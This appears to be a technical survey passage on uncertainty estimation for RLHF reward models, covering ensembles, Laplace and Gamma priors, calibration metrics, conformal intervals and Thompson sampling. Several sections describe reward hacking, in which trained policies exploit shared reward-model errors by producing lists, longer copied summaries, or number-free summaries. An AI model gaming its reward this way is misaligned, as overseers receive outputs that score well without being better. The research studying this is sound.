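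Ensembles selected better summaries than a single model did, and pretrain ensembles selected the best ones. As scored by a judge model of roughly 11 billion parameters from the same T5 family, summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the mean of a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% for the mean of a pretrain ensemble. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean lowered the ensemble win rates slightly, to 87.2% and 89.5%. Most of the benefit came from averaging out errors, which does not require measuring uncertainty.

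Reinforcement learning made the differences larger. The table gives the judge's average reward for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models.

| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tune, mean | Fine-tune, mean minus s.d. | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, mean minus s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

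At the lowest KL weight, using different pretraining runs raised the reward of the mean rule by 1.18. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the reward by 0.20 in the fine-tune ensemble and lowered it by 0.58 in the pretrain ensemble. Every method did worse at a KL weight of 0.025 than at 0.05, so none of these ensembles removed the need for the KL penalty. Lowering the KL weight did less harm with larger reward models. With 3 billion parameters, lowering it from 0.025 to 0.01 reduced the reward only for the single model, from 2.32 to 2.25, while the mean of the pretrain ensemble rose from 2.55 to 2.65.

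Pretraining five networks takes far more compute than fine-tuning one network five times, so later work looked for ensembles that need less. Yang and colleagues summarize two results from 2024. Shun Zhang and colleagues found that ensembles of LoRA adapters improved best-of-n sampling about as much as ensembles of full models, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues argued that the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles are too similar, and added a regularization term to make the adapters differ more. Such a term can increase disagreement where there are no data, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the term's strength, which is another modeling assumption, much like λ in the Laplace approximation. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members of these efficient ensembles still share one pretraining run.

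### Errors that every member shares

Pretrain ensembles also failed in ways that the spread of their members' rewards did not reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features that became much more common during reinforcement learning and found five. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After the policy was trained against a pretrain ensemble, about half of its responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Policies trained against individual members changed in the same ways.

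The algebra explains why disagreement cannot expose such errors. Write member i's score for a response as

r_i = r* + b + e_i

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share and e_i is the member's own error. The difference between any two members' scores is e_i − e_j, so b cancels. The standard deviation, the range and every other measure of spread depend only on these differences, so they are the same whether b is 0 or 10. The average score does contain b, but only as part of r* + b. If people liked lists more and the models were right about it, every member would produce exactly the same scores.

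Spread can still be a useful warning if members tend to disagree on the responses they all overrate. That is an assumption about the network and the data, and the list-writing policies show that it can fail. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness.

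*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* describes what happens as such an ensemble grows. Suppose a developer trains n reward models independently by the same procedure and optimizes a policy for their average score under a KL penalty. Let r̄ be the average score over all the models that the procedure could produce. The theorem states that, for bounded rewards, the policy's expected true reward converges to that of the policy optimized for r̄, with an error of order 1/√n. This limit is the true optimum if r̄ equals the true reward, but if all the models share an error, adding more of them still leads to the best policy for the wrong reward.

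The proof combines two facts. The average of n independent scores typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. And if two rewards r and q are close on the starting policy's responses, the policies optimized for them have similar true rewards:

difference in true reward ≤ C × (s.d. of true reward) × (root-mean-square difference between r and q)

The constant C is at most exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 5 billion. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which the error shrinks (quadrupling the ensemble halves it), but it guarantees nothing useful about an ensemble of five. It also covers only the mean of the scores, without a penalty for spread, and the paper does not test it with ensemble experiments.

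A small example shows how much a shared error can matter. Suppose 8% of the starting policy's responses are lists, and the true reward is −1 for a list and 0 for any other response. All members overrate lists by 2 on average, so an infinitely large ensemble scores them at +1. With β = 0.25, the best policy for this score multiplies the odds of a list by exp(4), or about 55, and writes lists 83% of the time. Its true reward is −0.83, compared with −0.08 before training. With an unbiased ensemble, lists would fall to 0.16% of responses.

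Now suppose the members' scores for lists have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their scores for other responses are identical. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the score of a list to +0.8, and the policy still writes lists 68% of the time. The developer would need k = 5 to bring lists back to their original 8%. Such a large k would also penalize good responses on which the members disagree.

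### What a gold reward model can measure

A judge can make the same errors. If the judge in this example also overrates lists by 2, its score rises from +0.08 to +0.83 while the true reward falls from −0.08 to −0.83. A gold model can show that a method removes errors specific to the proxy, but it gives misleading results for any error it shares with the proxy.

How serious this is depends on where the judge comes from. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the gold model that judges the results also produced the training labels, so its mistakes count as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own experiments.

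Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels, but their main judge was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models it judged. It was only slightly more accurate than those models, agreeing with people on 71.5% of held-out dialogue comparisons, compared with 69.2% for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The team therefore repeated the evaluation by prompting PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to choose between responses. Ensembles again ranked above single models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

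Training the evaluating reward model on separate data does not remove all the errors it shares with the one guiding the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who trained one reward model to guide the policy and another, on different comparisons, to evaluate it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both models began from networks pretrained on the same text, the gap between their scores may understate the amount of reward hacking.

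These differences help explain why the two ensemble studies reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues, who used labels from the judge itself, report that conservative optimization practically eliminates overoptimization in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Their result is the better guide to what happens outside a simulation because they used human labels and checked the outputs for patterns that no reward model penalized.

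### Varying the penalty with a fixed prior

Yang and colleagues tested a Bayesian reward model in place of an ensemble. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter proxy with LoRA, used the Laplace approximation to get a mean and variance for each score, and judged the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When they selected responses by the ordinary score, the gold reward eventually fell as the number of candidates increased. Penalizing uncertainty gave considerably better results, especially with many candidates.

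Yang and colleagues subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance, with k between 1 and 30. The two penalties performed similarly at moderate k. Above k = 10, the standard-deviation penalty reduced performance more, and they describe the variance penalty as more robust. Scale may explain part of the difference. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and k is 30, the standard-deviation penalty is 3 points and the variance penalty is 0.3.

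Yang and colleagues did not vary the prior precision λ in this comparison or report its value, though they give the rank of the adapters, the learning rate and the other training settings. They also set weight decay to zero, so they trained the proxy without the Gaussian prior that the Laplace approximation assumes. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues traced poor estimates of λ to the same mismatch.

The results for different values of k give some indirect information about λ. Where the prior supplies nearly all the uncertainty, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√λ, so multiplying k by 30 has the same effect on the penalty as dividing λ by 900. This equivalence does not hold for familiar responses. Suppose a familiar response has a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all of it in directions that the data determine well, and an unfamiliar one has a standard deviation of 1, all of it from the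 prior. Tripling k raises the penalties from 0.1 and 1 to 0.3 and 3. Dividing λ by 9 leaves the first penalty near 0.1 and raises the second to 3. Widening the prior can therefore increase the penalty on unfamiliar responses without much affecting familiar ones, which raising k cannot do. An experiment would have to vary both settings to show which combination works best.

### A non-negative prior

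Duan and colleagues changed the shape of the prior in larger reward models. Their score is a sum over 1,024 factors, each the product of two non-negative numbers. One measures how strongly the response shows the factor, and the other measures how much the factor counts across all responses. Both have a Gamma(1, 1) prior, whose mean and standard deviation are 1 and whose density is highest at zero. This prior is meant to make most factors drop out, including those that reflect superficial features such as length.

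The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on two 2-billion-parameter language models. InfoRM is a competing method that compresses the network's representation to filter out irrelevant features.

| Language model | Comparisons | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Non-negative | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40,000 | 64.5% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma | 400,000 | 68.2% | 73.2% | 72.7% |
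| Gemma 2 | 40,000 | 75.7% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 400,000 | 77.5% | 79.5% | 80.7% |

The non-negative model's advantage over the ordinary model shrank with ten times as much data, as expected if the advantage came from built-in assumptions. On comparisons where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12 for the non-negative model and 0.49 for the ordinary one. But InfoRM came within 1.3 points of the non-negative model in every row of the table, so similar improvements are possible without a Gamma prior.

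Duan and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter language models with PPO, using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter reward model. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight benchmarks. However, their printed baseline averages do not match the individual benchmark scores, which give gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first model's gain comes from a trivia test and a reading test, and its average over the other six benchmarks rises by only 0.6 points. For the second model, four of the five competing reward methods have higher averages than theirs.

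Judgments of open-ended responses were more favorable. GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained model to its starting point in 50% of comparisons and preferred the starting point in 22%, with the rest ties. Two human experts each judged 50 pairs. One preferred the trained model by 52% to 42% and the other by 50% to 20%. These judgments don't rely on a gold reward model, but they compare the trained policy only with its starting point. A comparison with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model would be needed to show what the non-negative model contributed.

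The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the prior. Duan and colleagues kept Gamma(1, 1) throughout and varied only η, the weight on the KL divergence between the fitted distributions and the prior. RewardBench accuracy was 72.7% at η = 10⁻⁶ and 72.5% at their preferred value of 10⁻⁵, though 10⁻⁶ did worst overall. In the standard objective, averaged over 40,000 comparisons, η would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the shared weights and 1 for each response's factors. Using 10⁻⁵ for both is close to standard for the shared weights but 100,000 times too small for the factors, so the Gamma prior probably has little influence on the uncertainty reported for an individual response.

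The shape of the approximating distribution has a clearer effect. Duan and colleagues fit a Weibull distribution to each factor and restrict its shape parameter to values above 1, which makes the standard deviation smaller than the mean. A factor with a mean near zero therefore has almost no spread. If a response is so unfamiliar that it activates none of the learned factors, the model assigns it a low score with near certainty, whereas a wide Gaussian prior would give high uncertainty. The low score may still protect against reward hacking, but a system that explores responses because they are uncertain would not choose this one on that basis.

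### Penalizing distance from familiar responses

A penalty can also measure how unusual a response is, which avoids relying on disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a paper on reward hacking from 2025, derives one from the features of responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. Let Σ be the covariance of those features, h the features of a new response and Δ the difference between the true and learned reward weights. Suppose the error on familiar responses is limited, so that ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

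Δᵀh ≥ −√B × √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The learned reward can therefore exceed the true reward by at most the right-hand side without its minus sign. Subtracting this amount from the learned reward gives a lower bound on the true reward. The paper's version of the penalty uses the distance from a reference vector.

This penalty can protect against an error that all members of an ensemble share. If 8% of familiar responses are lists, a list is 3.4 standard deviations from the average on that feature, and any other response is only 0.3 away. The penalty on lists is then more than ten times as large, regardless of how the reward models score them. It is equally large if people really do prefer lists, so it also steers the policy away from some good responses.

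The assumptions are now in the choice of B and Σ. The formula has the same form as k standard deviations under the Laplace approximation, with √B in place of k and Σ in place of the curvature H. But Σ measures how much a feature varies among responses, which can differ from how much annotators have revealed about it. If a feature varies between responses to different prompts but is always the same for the two responses in a comparison, it counts as familiar even though the comparisons contain no information about its reward. And if a feature never varies among familiar responses, Σ has no inverse. Adding λI to Σ fixes this, but the penalty in that direction then depends on λ again.

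*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies policies that first learn from a fixed set of comparisons and later continue training on their own outputs. In the first stage, a conservatism coefficient keeps the policy near a reference model. The paper reports that a larger coefficient can increase reward hacking in the later stage, when the policy reaches responses unlike those in the reward models' training data, although developers commonly assume that it makes this stage safer. The reward and the measure of uncertainty both come from an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different resamples of the data, so an error that all three shared would raise the reward without raising the measured uncertainty.

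## Tests of calibration on held-out and unfamiliar data

A policy trained against an uncertainty-penalized reward can perform well even if the uncertainty estimates are too large or too small, because its performance may come from averaging or a well-tuned penalty. Calibration tests compare a reward model's probabilities with people's actual choices, without using a policy. They need much less compute than policy training, so engineers can run them on many models and settings.

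### Calibrated predictions and calibrated bounds

A reward model is calibrated if responses win as often as it predicts, so that those given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, engineers group held-out comparisons into bins by predicted probability, then average the gaps between each bin's mean prediction and its actual win rate, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons. Suppose one bin has 600 predictions that average 70% and come true 65% of the time, and another has 400 that average 90% and come true 88% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

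The ECE ignores the standard deviation s of a score, so *RewardUQ* also tests bounds. If each score has a mean μ and bounds μ ± k·s, the highest plausible probability that A beats B is

upper bound = σ((μ_A + k·s_A) − (μ_B − k·s_B))

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts comparisons by this upper bound and measures only how far the actual share of wins exceeds it. Using lower bounds gives the same figure, because the test includes every comparison in both orders.

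The formula adds the two responses' uncertainties even when their errors are the same. Suppose the means are 1 apart, each standard deviation is 1, and k = 2. The bounds on the probability are then 5% and 99%. If the two errors were independent, the gap would have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the bounds would be 14% and 98%. If all the uncertainty came from a constant that both scores share, the gap would be known exactly, and both bounds should be 73%.

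A low EBCE is weak evidence that s is the right size. Bounds of 0% and 100% have an EBCE of zero because no share of wins can fall outside them. With s = 0, both bounds equal the prediction, so the EBCE is also zero if the predictions are calibrated. Averaging within bins also hides errors. Suppose the bounds are 60% and 80% for a large group of comparisons, but the true probability is 50% for half of them and 90% for the rest. The true probability is outside the bounds for every comparison, but the average is 70%, so the EBCE is zero.

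*RewardUQ* therefore ranks models by a score that also depends on the width of the bounds. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses' rewards do not overlap. Let a be the accuracy, and let T and F be the shares of all comparisons on which the model is confidently right and confidently wrong. Then

ranking score = T / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 50% of comparisons and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.46. Setting s = 0 would make every prediction confident and lower the score to 0.40, while a very large s would lower it to 0. But a model with 90% accuracy and s = 0 scores 0.62, so higher accuracy can outweigh a useless measure of uncertainty.

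### Four methods on the same benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian linear head. The table gives the number of ensemble members or random dropout masks, and k, the number of standard deviations used to set the bounds.

| Method | What varies | k |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer networks on one frozen language model | 2 |
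| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16, each with its own head | not stated |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer | 2 |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for one linear head | 0.5 |

The researchers built these on six Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million comparisons. Because of the computing required, they tested the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

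They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets with about 77,000 and 273,000. Among settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on about 1,000 validation comparisons, they picked the one with the highest ranking score. A validation set of this size measures calibration only roughly, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance if its predictions were spread evenly over ten bins.

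The final test was RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network frozen did much better on the Skywork models, but did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout on the ordinary Qwen3 models. Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns that the team attributes to overconfidence.

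The benefit of the Skywork models also shows how much a Bayesian head's uncertainty can omit. A frozen Skywork network contains information from over 400 times as many comparisons as there are in the head's UltraFeedback training data. The Laplace approximation treats the network's features as fixed, so errors in them add nothing to s.

Calibration was similar across methods. According to the project page for *RewardUQ*, the ECE stayed below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04 in all configurations. *RewardUQ* itself reports only that errors "typically" stay below these limits, and that the EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, possibly from overfitting. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their more extreme predictions. Both limits are looser than the thresholds the models had met on UltraFeedback,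 so calibration may have worsened somewhat on the less familiar benchmark.

### Assumptions hidden in the settings

The calibration test restricts the prior very little, as the settings behind these results show. For the Bayesian head, the search over prior precisions selected λ = 0.001 for two of the ten language models, 0.01 for five and 0.1 for three. The search tried only these three values, so half of the selections lie at an edge of the grid, and a better value may lie outside it. For features of the same size, the standard deviation in an unseen direction is ten times larger at λ = 0.001 than at λ = 0.1. The selected values are not directly comparable across language models because their features differ in scale, but even neighboring values in the grid give very different uncertainty for the same model.

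In the ensemble of small heads, the search also turned off the pull toward the random starting weights for two language models, although this pull is meant to keep the heads different. For three other models, it turned off the penalty on the constant that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined, although the paper calls this penalty crucial in practice.

The number of standard deviations, k, determines how often the bounds should contain the true value. If a score has a Gaussian distribution, bounds at two standard deviations contain the true value 95% of the time, compared with 38% for bounds at half a standard deviation. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 for the Bayesian head would make every interval four times as wide.

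Leaving the weights w out of the curvature also narrows the Bayesian head's intervals. Because w is at most 1/4, the variance in directions with plenty of data is at least four times too small, and nearly ten times too small if typical comparisons have a predicted gap of 2.

The effects of these choices multiply. For near-ties in a well-covered direction, leaving out the weights halves the standard deviation, and setting k = 0.5 halves the interval again. The bounds then lie a quarter of a correct standard deviation from the mean and would contain the true value only 20% of the time. They could still have a low EBCE, because calibrated average predictions are enough to produce one.

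*RewardUQ* uses λ in two senses, which makes the width still harder to interpret. With λ = 0.01 and 62,000 comparisons, the peak corresponds to a prior precision of 620, or a standard deviation of 0.04 for each weight, but the curvature uses a precision of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10. With 273,000 comparisons and the same λ, the peak's precision rises to 2,730 and the curvature's stays at 0.01. Because λ controls both how strongly training shrinks the scores and how wide the bounds are where data are lacking, its selected value does not estimate the width of a single prior.

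### Whether disagreement tracks error

A more demanding test is whether uncertainty is higher where the model's errors are larger. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran this test on ensembles that compare summaries. They fine-tuned all members of each ensemble from the same small pretrained language model, with sizes ranging from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters across ensembles. The members had different randomly initialized final layers and, in most runs, were trained on different random halves of the data.

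Gleave and Irving could not determine the true probability that people prefer one summary to another from human labels, so they used an "oracle", a reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons. They sampled new labels from its predictions and trained ensembles on part of the data. They could then measure each prediction's error exactly, as the KL divergence from the oracle's probability, and compare it with the variance among the ensemble's predictions.

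The average predictions were well calibrated, and more so for larger models and datasets. But the rank correlation between variance and error was only 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities followed a joint Gaussian distribution after rescaling, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, given two comparisons, the one with higher variance has the larger error 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the members on different halves of the data did not significantly improve the correlation.

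The ensemble's poor uncertainty estimates were also little help in choosing what to label. The ensemble selected 4,096 comparisons, each from 16 random candidates. Picking the candidate with the most disagreement gave no significant gain in accuracy over choosing at random. Picking the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50% gave no significant gain either, and this method often finds pairs on which people's choices are very noisy.

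Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained network. Staying close to that network lets each member learn from few labels, but it also limits how much they can disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that models from different pretraining runs disagree more, which supports this explanation. Like a gold reward model, the oracle is limited because its own errors count as correct. The test also covered only summarization, and the correlation could differ for open-ended dialogue.

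### What counts as far from the data

Yang and colleagues base their Bayesian reward model on the idea that it should be more uncertain further from its training data. Two studies of neural networks in general give reasons to doubt that Bayesian inference has this property. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a counterexample. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, one of them true, and they make different predictions for every input. Enough data from a small region will identify the true one, and all uncertainty will disappear, even for inputs far outside that region.

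A linear reward head behaves similarly. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, but its predicted reward grows just as fast. Suppose it has learned from responses with up to three sources that each additional source is worth 0.50 points, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a response with 100 sources, it predicts that they add 50 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The lower bound with k = 2 is still 46 points, although nobody has compared such responses and most people would find them unreadable.

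Other models behave differently because they assume something else about how rewards vary. A Gaussian process is a prior directly over functions, in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between two inputs. For the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, inputs at a distance d have a covariance of exp(−d²/2l²), where the length scale l says how quickly the function may change. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the value at one input is known exactly, the standard deviation at distance d is

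√(1 − exp(−d²/l²))

Consider the posterior standard deviation of the reward in a Gaussian process model with a squared-exponential kernel, unit prior variance and one noiseless observation. At a distance of 1 from the observation, it is 0.80 for a length scale of 1 and 0.10 for a length scale of 10. Uncertainty returns to its prior level far from the data, but the assumed length scale determines how far away that is.

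Very wide neural networks with random weights are Gaussian processes, with kernels that depend on the architecture. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) used this connection to compute exact posteriors on a small artificial dataset with two clusters of points. Under an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. Under the kernel of a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, uncertainty did not follow the clusters well. They found similar results for narrower networks, whose posteriors they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate method, so poor approximation alone does not explain the problem.

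A ReLU network without constant terms illustrates part of the reason. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, whatever its weights are. If the data determine the output at some input x, they also determine the output at 10x, so the uncertainty is zero at both. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel would be uncertain about the output at 10x if 10x were many length scales from the data.

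D'Angelo and Henning argue that there is a trade-off between generalizing well and being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. The linear head can predict the reward for a fourth source because it assumes that each source is worth the same, but that assumption also makes it confident about the hundredth. A model with an RBF kernel and a short length scale would be uncertain about the hundredth source, but it would also learn less about the fourth. Some architectures, such as networks with cosine units, can approximate an RBF kernel, but an engineer would still have to choose a length scale. Both studies used low-dimensional problems for their demonstrations, so they show that the property can fail but don't measure how often it fails in language models.

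### When exact Bayesian averaging does worse

A prior can also make the predictions themselves worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares image classifiers that average over posterior samples from HMC with classifiers that use only the weights at the posterior peak. Covariate shift means the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. On ordinary test images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, averaging was over five percentage points more accurate. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the peak weights.

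Their explanation starts from handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. The network multiplies these zeros by its first-layer weights, so the weights on those pixels don't affect its predictions for the training images. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior, as in the unseen directions of a linear reward head. Training to the peak of the posterior sets the weight to zero. Posterior samples give it random values, which affect the predictions when noise makes the corner pixels nonzero. The same happens whenever a fixed linear combination of the inputs is always zero in the training data.

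In a linear model, these random weights would cancel in the average, but in a network with ReLU units they may not. Suppose a unit receives a total input of 1 from familiar features, and a feature that was always zero in training now equals 1. At the posterior's peak, the new feature has weight zero and the unit's output is 1. Averaged over the posterior, the output is 1.08 if λ = 1 and 4.5 if λ = 0.01. This change affects later layers, so a wide prior can distort predictions that would stay the same with the peak weights.

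Izmailov and colleagues found the problem with several kinds of image corruption and in both small and larger networks. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were nearly 20 points less accurate than the posterior's peak. Neither replacing the Gaussian prior with heavier-tailed ones nor making the posterior much more concentrated solved the problem. On a second dataset of natural images, however, averaging was more accurate than the peak, though less accurate than an ensemble of ten separately trained networks.

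"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" proposes a prior that gives first-layer weights low variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. It reports that this prior makes predictions more robust, and that another prior, which limits the sum of the weights, improves them further. For a reward model, however, such a prior would remove the high uncertainty that a conservative system relies on as a warning. If the prior variance in an unseen direction falls from 10 to 0.01, the standard deviation for a response one unit away falls from 3.2 to 0.1, and the uncertainty penalty shrinks with it.

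The loss of accuracy also doesn't carry over directly to the Bayesian reward models in use. In a linear head or the linearized form of Laplace-LoRA, the mean score is the score at the peak, and random weights affect only s. Izmailov and colleagues explain that many approximate methods avoid the problem. A classifier with 44% accuracy could still be useful if it reported high uncertainty on the images it got wrong, which accuracy doesn't measure.

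### Intervals from a calibration set

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval without a prior over weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models trained on numerical ratings. The network predicts several quantiles of the rating a response will receive, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings fall below. Each step between neighboring quantiles should contain an equal share of the ratings. Ratings held back from training then determine how many steps an interval must include.

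For each held-back rating, the method counts the steps in the shortest block that contains it. If there are 999 ratings and the goal is 90% coverage, it takes the 900th smallest count. A new response gets the shortest block with that many steps. If the new rating comes from the same process as the other 999, its count is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the block contains the rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network predicts the quantiles badly, as long as wider blocks always contain the narrower ones.

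The method replaces a prior with the assumption that the ratings are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Ratings of a starting policy's responses are generally not exchangeable with a later rating of a trained policy's response. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimization could make the intervals less reliable.

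The guarantee also applies only to average coverage across responses. Coverage of 94.4% on nine-tenths of the responses and 50% on the rest still averages 90%. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response as the calibration set grows, but only if the network's quantiles approach the true ones. Calibration chooses one number of steps for all responses, but the trained network determines the widths of the steps, so the widths for unfamiliar responses depend on how the network extrapolates.

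These intervals also differ from a posterior standard deviation because they are meant to contain a person's rating, so they include disagreement among annotators. If half the annotators give a response 2 and half give it 4, no amount of data will make a 90% interval narrow. A system that explored wherever intervals were wide would keep requesting ratings of this response after it had nothing left to learn from them.

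Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets by measuring how well it predicted ratings for the half of responses with the narrowest intervals. It explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variance in those ratings. The best competing methods explained 53%, 77% and 95.5%, and an ordinary model tested on random halves explained 36%, 56% and 85%. These figures depend on both prediction accuracy and how well each method ranks responses by uncertainty, so they do not measure whether 90% intervals contain 90% of ratings. The tests did not involve training a policy.

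The proposed training method would need intervals of the right width, because it converts each width into a noise variance and gives noisier scores less weight. A 90% Gaussian interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the full width by 1.645, which makes the variance four times too large. The method also estimates the variance of the real differences between responses by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the scores. If the real differences and the noise each have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2, and the correct noise variance gives each score a weight of 0.5. With the inflated noise variance of 4, the subtraction gives a negative number, which the method replaces with a value close to zero, so the weight is also close to zero. How cautious the resulting policy will be therefore depends on this formula as well as on the calibration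 of the intervals.

### Responses that a policy seeks out

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty without training a policy, because the outcome of training depends on many other things. This is a sensible way to find models that are badly calibrated even on ordinary data. But an average over ordinary data weights each kind of response by its frequency, and optimization changes those frequencies.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.1% of responses a 99% chance of beating a typical response, when the real chance is 50%. If the model is perfectly calibrated on all other responses, its ECE is 0.0005, one hundredth of the threshold in *RewardUQ*. If these responses also have the highest scores, best-of-n sampling with 1,000 candidates will choose one 63% of the time. With the 12,500 candidates that Yang and colleagues used, it will almost always choose one.

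Reinforcement learning can exploit reward model errors that a held-out test would probably miss. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, overrating a kind of response by one point multiplies its odds by 22,000. A kind that makes up one in 22,000 responses could then become half of the policy's output. The 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback would contain about six such responses if they were equally common there, and a validation set of 1,000 comparisons would probably contain none. In a related result, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed increasingly on the outputs of a policy trained against one of them.

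A coverage guarantee can still hold in a weaker form after limited selection. Best-of-n sampling makes any response at most n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the share of intervals that miss by at most n. If 10% miss before selection, the bound reaches 100% at n = 10 and guarantees nothing. To ensure that at most 10% miss after choosing the best of 16, an engineer would need intervals that miss at most 0.6% of the time before selection. For the best of 12,500, the limit is 0.0008%, and calibrating such intervals would take at least 125,000 ratings. The engineer could test coverage directly with far fewer ratings by labeling the selected responses, but would have to collect new labels as the policy changed.

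## Theory and experiments on exploration

An exploring system uses its uncertainty to choose what to ask people next, so its prior affects which data it collects as well as how it interprets them.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a rule for learning by trial that is now called Thompson sampling. In each round, the system draws one reward function at random from its posterior. It then chooses the response with the highest score under that function and updates the posterior on the feedback.

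Suppose a system can show either a familiar response, whose reward is known to be 0, or an unfamiliar one, whose prior mean reward is −1 but whose true reward is +1. If the prior standard deviation is 1, 16% of draws for the unfamiliar response are above 0, so the system tries it after about six rounds on average and starts to correct its estimate. If the standard deviation is 0.25, only about one draw in 32,000 is above 0. Until then, the system shows only the familiar response and learns nothing about the other one.

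A prior that is too wide makes the system waste queries. Suppose 100 unfamiliar responses all have a true reward of −1. With a standard deviation of 10, nearly half the draws for each are above 0, so the system almost always picks an untried response. It spends roughly its first 100 rounds trying each one once. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it would waste hardly any rounds.

### The cost of a bad prior

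Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measure this cost by regret, the expected reward a system loses by not always choosing the best action. They study a special setting with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and two candidate models of the rewards, one of which is true. Let p be the prior probability of the true model and T the number of rounds. The worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. They prove matching lower bounds for both cases. Their upper bounds also assume that no observed reward is much more probable under one model than under the other.

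For T = 10,000, and leaving out constant factors, the formulas give these values:

| Prior probability of the true model | Order of worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 |
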